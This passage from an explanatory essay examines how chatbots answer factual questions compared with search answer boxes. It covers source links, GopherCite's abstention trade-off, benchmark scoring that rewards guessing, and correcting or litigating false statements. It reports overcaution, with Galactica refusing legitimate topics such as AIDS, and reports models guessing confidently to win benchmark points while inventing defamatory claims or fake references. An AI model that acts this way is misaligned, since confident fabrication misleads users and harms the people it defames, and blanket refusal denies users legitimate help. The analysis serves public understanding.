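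More recent figures look better, though they come from different tests. Xu and colleagues' 2026 audit of AI Overviews found that 11 percent of claims lacked proper support. The Northwestern study found much worse results for health answers.

Links to sources protect readers mainly when readers follow them. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one, so they rarely used those links to check it. Some of the difference between 8 and 15 percent may come from the searches themselves, since Google tends to show summaries for questions that a few sentences can answer.

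Links may still reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding and colleagues, 2025), participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were chosen at random. Trust fell among those who looked at the sources.

DeepMind had tried a way around this. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a model that printed the supporting passage beside its answer. Their software forced each quotation to match the source word for word, so the model could not invent one. Readers could compare the claim with the passage without clicking, much as they could with a featured snippet. Most chatbots today put a small link after a sentence instead.

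An exact quotation can still mislead, as Google's seizure advice had shown. Menick and colleagues made the same point about their own system, which sometimes found real evidence for a false claim.

### When a system should not answer

GopherCite could also decline to answer. It wrote several candidate answers to each question, a second model scored them, and the system declined if even the best score was too low. Google had long applied a similar rule to featured snippets, showing one only if a passage matched the question well enough. DeepMind did not mention featured snippets in this connection, so it seems to have reinvented the approach.

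When GopherCite answered every simple factual question, raters judged 80 percent of the answers plausible and well supported. When it skipped the third of the questions it was least sure of, the share rose to 90 percent of the answers it gave. On questions that called for an explanation, skipping a third raised the share from 67 to 80 percent.

These percentages don't count the good answers lost when GopherCite skips questions. If it answers 300 simple questions, it gives 240 good answers and 60 bad ones. If it skips 100 of them, it gives 180 good answers and 20 bad ones, so it avoids 40 bad answers but loses 60 good ones. The trade is better on the explanatory questions, where skipping the same number avoids about 59 bad answers and loses 41 good ones. Whether skipping questions is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

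OpenAI described the same difficulty when it launched ChatGPT, saying that training the model to be more cautious "causes it to decline questions that it ...". Withholding an answer box is less of a problem for a search engine, because users still get the links.

That is a reason for chatbots to decline less often than answer boxes did, but it doesn't justify almost never declining. In the EBU and BBC test, the four assistants declined only about 0.5 percent of the questions, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round. In Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, signaled doubt in 15 of its answers and never declined. Copilot declined more often than it answered, so a company could evidently release a chatbot that declined more often.

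### How scoring rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers a two-part explanation for this guessing.

A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but other facts are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little chance of learning it, though it has learned very well what a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

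"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test that asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, to give co-author Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Developers compare models on standard tests, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Of ten popular tests examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

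Their remedy is to take points away for mistakes and tell the model how many. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The table shows a model's expected score for answering. It is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than t.

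| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 9, it should answer only in the last row.

Two of OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. When OpenAI announced the paper, it published the models' results on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Oumi later used to test AI Overviews. The older o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model ranks higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, the older model scores −51 and the newer one scores −4.

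This account explains well why developers tolerate guessing, but it understates their responsibility. Nobody forces a company to train its models for these tests, and OpenAI is large enough to influence which tests people take seriously. The argument also leaves out users, who may prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can use a search engine, the scoring still rewards guessing if the search finds nothing useful.

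At least one widely read test now penalizes wrong answers. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which has 6,000 questions and takes away a point for each wrong answer. Only three of the models in its first comparison scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro, added days later, got slightly more than half the questions right, a record at the time. But on 88 percent of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The models took the test without web search, so the results describe how they answer from memory.

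Search engines had applied a higher standard to questions about health and money than to questions about films. Kalai and colleagues considered matching the penalty for a wrong answer to the likely harm, but thought this impractical for a general test because the harm depends on who is asking and why. A company that runs a chatbot knows more about its users than a test designer does, so it could set different thresholds for different subjects.

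### Getting a mistake corrected

People can use the feedback link under a featured snippet on Google to report a violation of Google's rules, wrong information, or an answer they don't like. A report does not guarantee a correction, but Google can take down that one snippet.

European courts made some of these voluntary protections mandatory. In a German case decided in May 2013, a businessman had found that Google's autocomplete added the words for "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. The Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but had to act once someone told it that a suggestion unlawfully violated a person's rights.

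A year later, the European Court of Justice decided the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard whose name still returned 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property when people searched for it. The court held that people could ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. This became known as the right to be forgotten, although the newspaper could keep the page online and people could still find it with other search terms.

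Both rulings rest on the assumption that a company can find and remove the offending item. ChatGPT launched with a feedback button, and OpenAI ran a contest with prizes for useful reports, but when a user reported a false statement, there was no item to remove. The same billions of numbers produce a chatbot's false statements and its true ones, and the next user may get different words.

The Austrian privacy group noyb tested this in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. OpenAI's filter on certain names was a cruder form of the same blocking.

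In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had given him a false account in which he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons. The account also included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer produced the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that Holmen had no way to find out.

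Researchers can edit individual facts in a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a few of a model's numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later tests found that such edits often failed to carry over to related facts, so a company that corrected Holmen's false criminal record this way would have to check every other question that might bring up the murders. Web search is more practical because a company can correct an answer by finding a better page, as search engines always have.

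### Who pays for a false answer

The first American defamation case against OpenAI to reach a decision ended in the company's favor. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit.

In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed *Walters v. OpenAI*. The court held that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the story as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and had soon established that the story was false. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. Walters had suffered no harm and had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

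The ruling may not help a company whose readers believe the answer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers canceled contracts because of the summary and is asking for at least $110 million. Google had shown the claim, with links that seemed to support it, to people looking the company up.

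The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, saying that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and continued to do so after he complained. Meta settled that August. In 2026, a German court held Google liable in a case about AI Overviews.

These cases don't yet amount to a rule, but the German approach of 2013 seems a sensible place to start. Under that approach, a company doesn't have to check everything in advance, but it is responsible once it knows about a mistake. For a chatbot, that duty would mean little unless the company also tested whether its fix worked when people phrased the question differently.

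### Did companies leave the protections out to win a race?

Of the possible explanations for these omissions, ignorance is the easiest to reject. Google's researchers had described the need for sources, OpenAI's researchers had built a model that cited them, and OpenAI said when it announced ChatGPT that the model tended to write "plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers.

The industry had also had a public warning two weeks before ChatGPT, when Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta took it down after three days because of its false answers, according to VentureBeat. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that it would write a paper "with relevant references", but some of the references were to papers that did not exist.

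Galactica had one protection used in search engines, a filter on users' queries. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that the model refused to write about racism or AIDS. So the filter blocked legitimate scientific subjects but did not stop the model from making up science on other subjects.

Google's managers gave a commercial reason for holding back. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had already had a conversational model, LaMDA, for some time. 9to5Google (2022) reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, agreed that chatbots met "a need that people seem to have". But CNBC reported that he said Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke that month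 of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*).

This claim was convenient for Google after a rival had beaten it to market, but it fits the company's earlier practice of building such models and keeping them from the public.

The caution did not last. Fortune (2023) reported from an internal memo that by the start of February, Google's managers had asked an AI team to prioritize "a response to ChatGPT". In March, weeks before Bard's release, employees asked their managers how it fitted with search (Mollman (2023)). The managers answered that Bard was not a search product, but acknowledged that they could not stop people from using it as one. If Bard was not a search product, it did not need search's protections, even though its users would ask it the same questions.

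OpenAI seems to have felt the pressure too. The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had told staff to get a chatbot out quickly, partly for fear that a competitor would release one first. When Galactica failed, Shah had told MIT Technology Review that companies feel they must release such systems because "otherwise someone else might" (*Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online*, 2022).

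The rival explanation, that the technology was not ready, is weakest for links to sources. Perplexity cited sources within days of ChatGPT's launch, with a tiny fraction of Google's resources. The citations were unreliable, and searching the web for every question cost money, but a company willing to spend a few more months could have offered them. Competition doesn't fully explain the missing links either, because Microsoft was competing as hard as anyone and its chatbot had links from the start. Microsoft already owned a search engine, which made links easy to add.

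For abstention, the technical explanation is much stronger. GopherCite could avoid bad answers only by withholding many good ones too, and OpenAI reported the same trade-off. But competition helps explain why progress was slow afterward, because the test scores that Kalai and colleagues blame are the ones companies use to show they are ahead.

Correction was the hardest of the three protections to provide, and still is. No competitor could reliably erase a false statement about one person from a chatbot, so OpenAI had no working method to copy. Competition can, however, explain why companies released chatbots without this ability.

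It may have mattered that OpenAI did not expect so many people to start using ChatGPT in place of a search engine. The company had called it a research preview and asked users to help find its faults, which is a reasonable way to treat an experiment with a modest audience.

Google had no such excuse in 2024, when AI Overviews told people to eat rocks. Liz Reid, its head of Search, then told employees that Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*. Eighteen months earlier, Dean had cited the risk of wrong answers as a reason to wait. Google's models had improved in the meantime, so its tolerance for error may have grown less than the two statements suggest.
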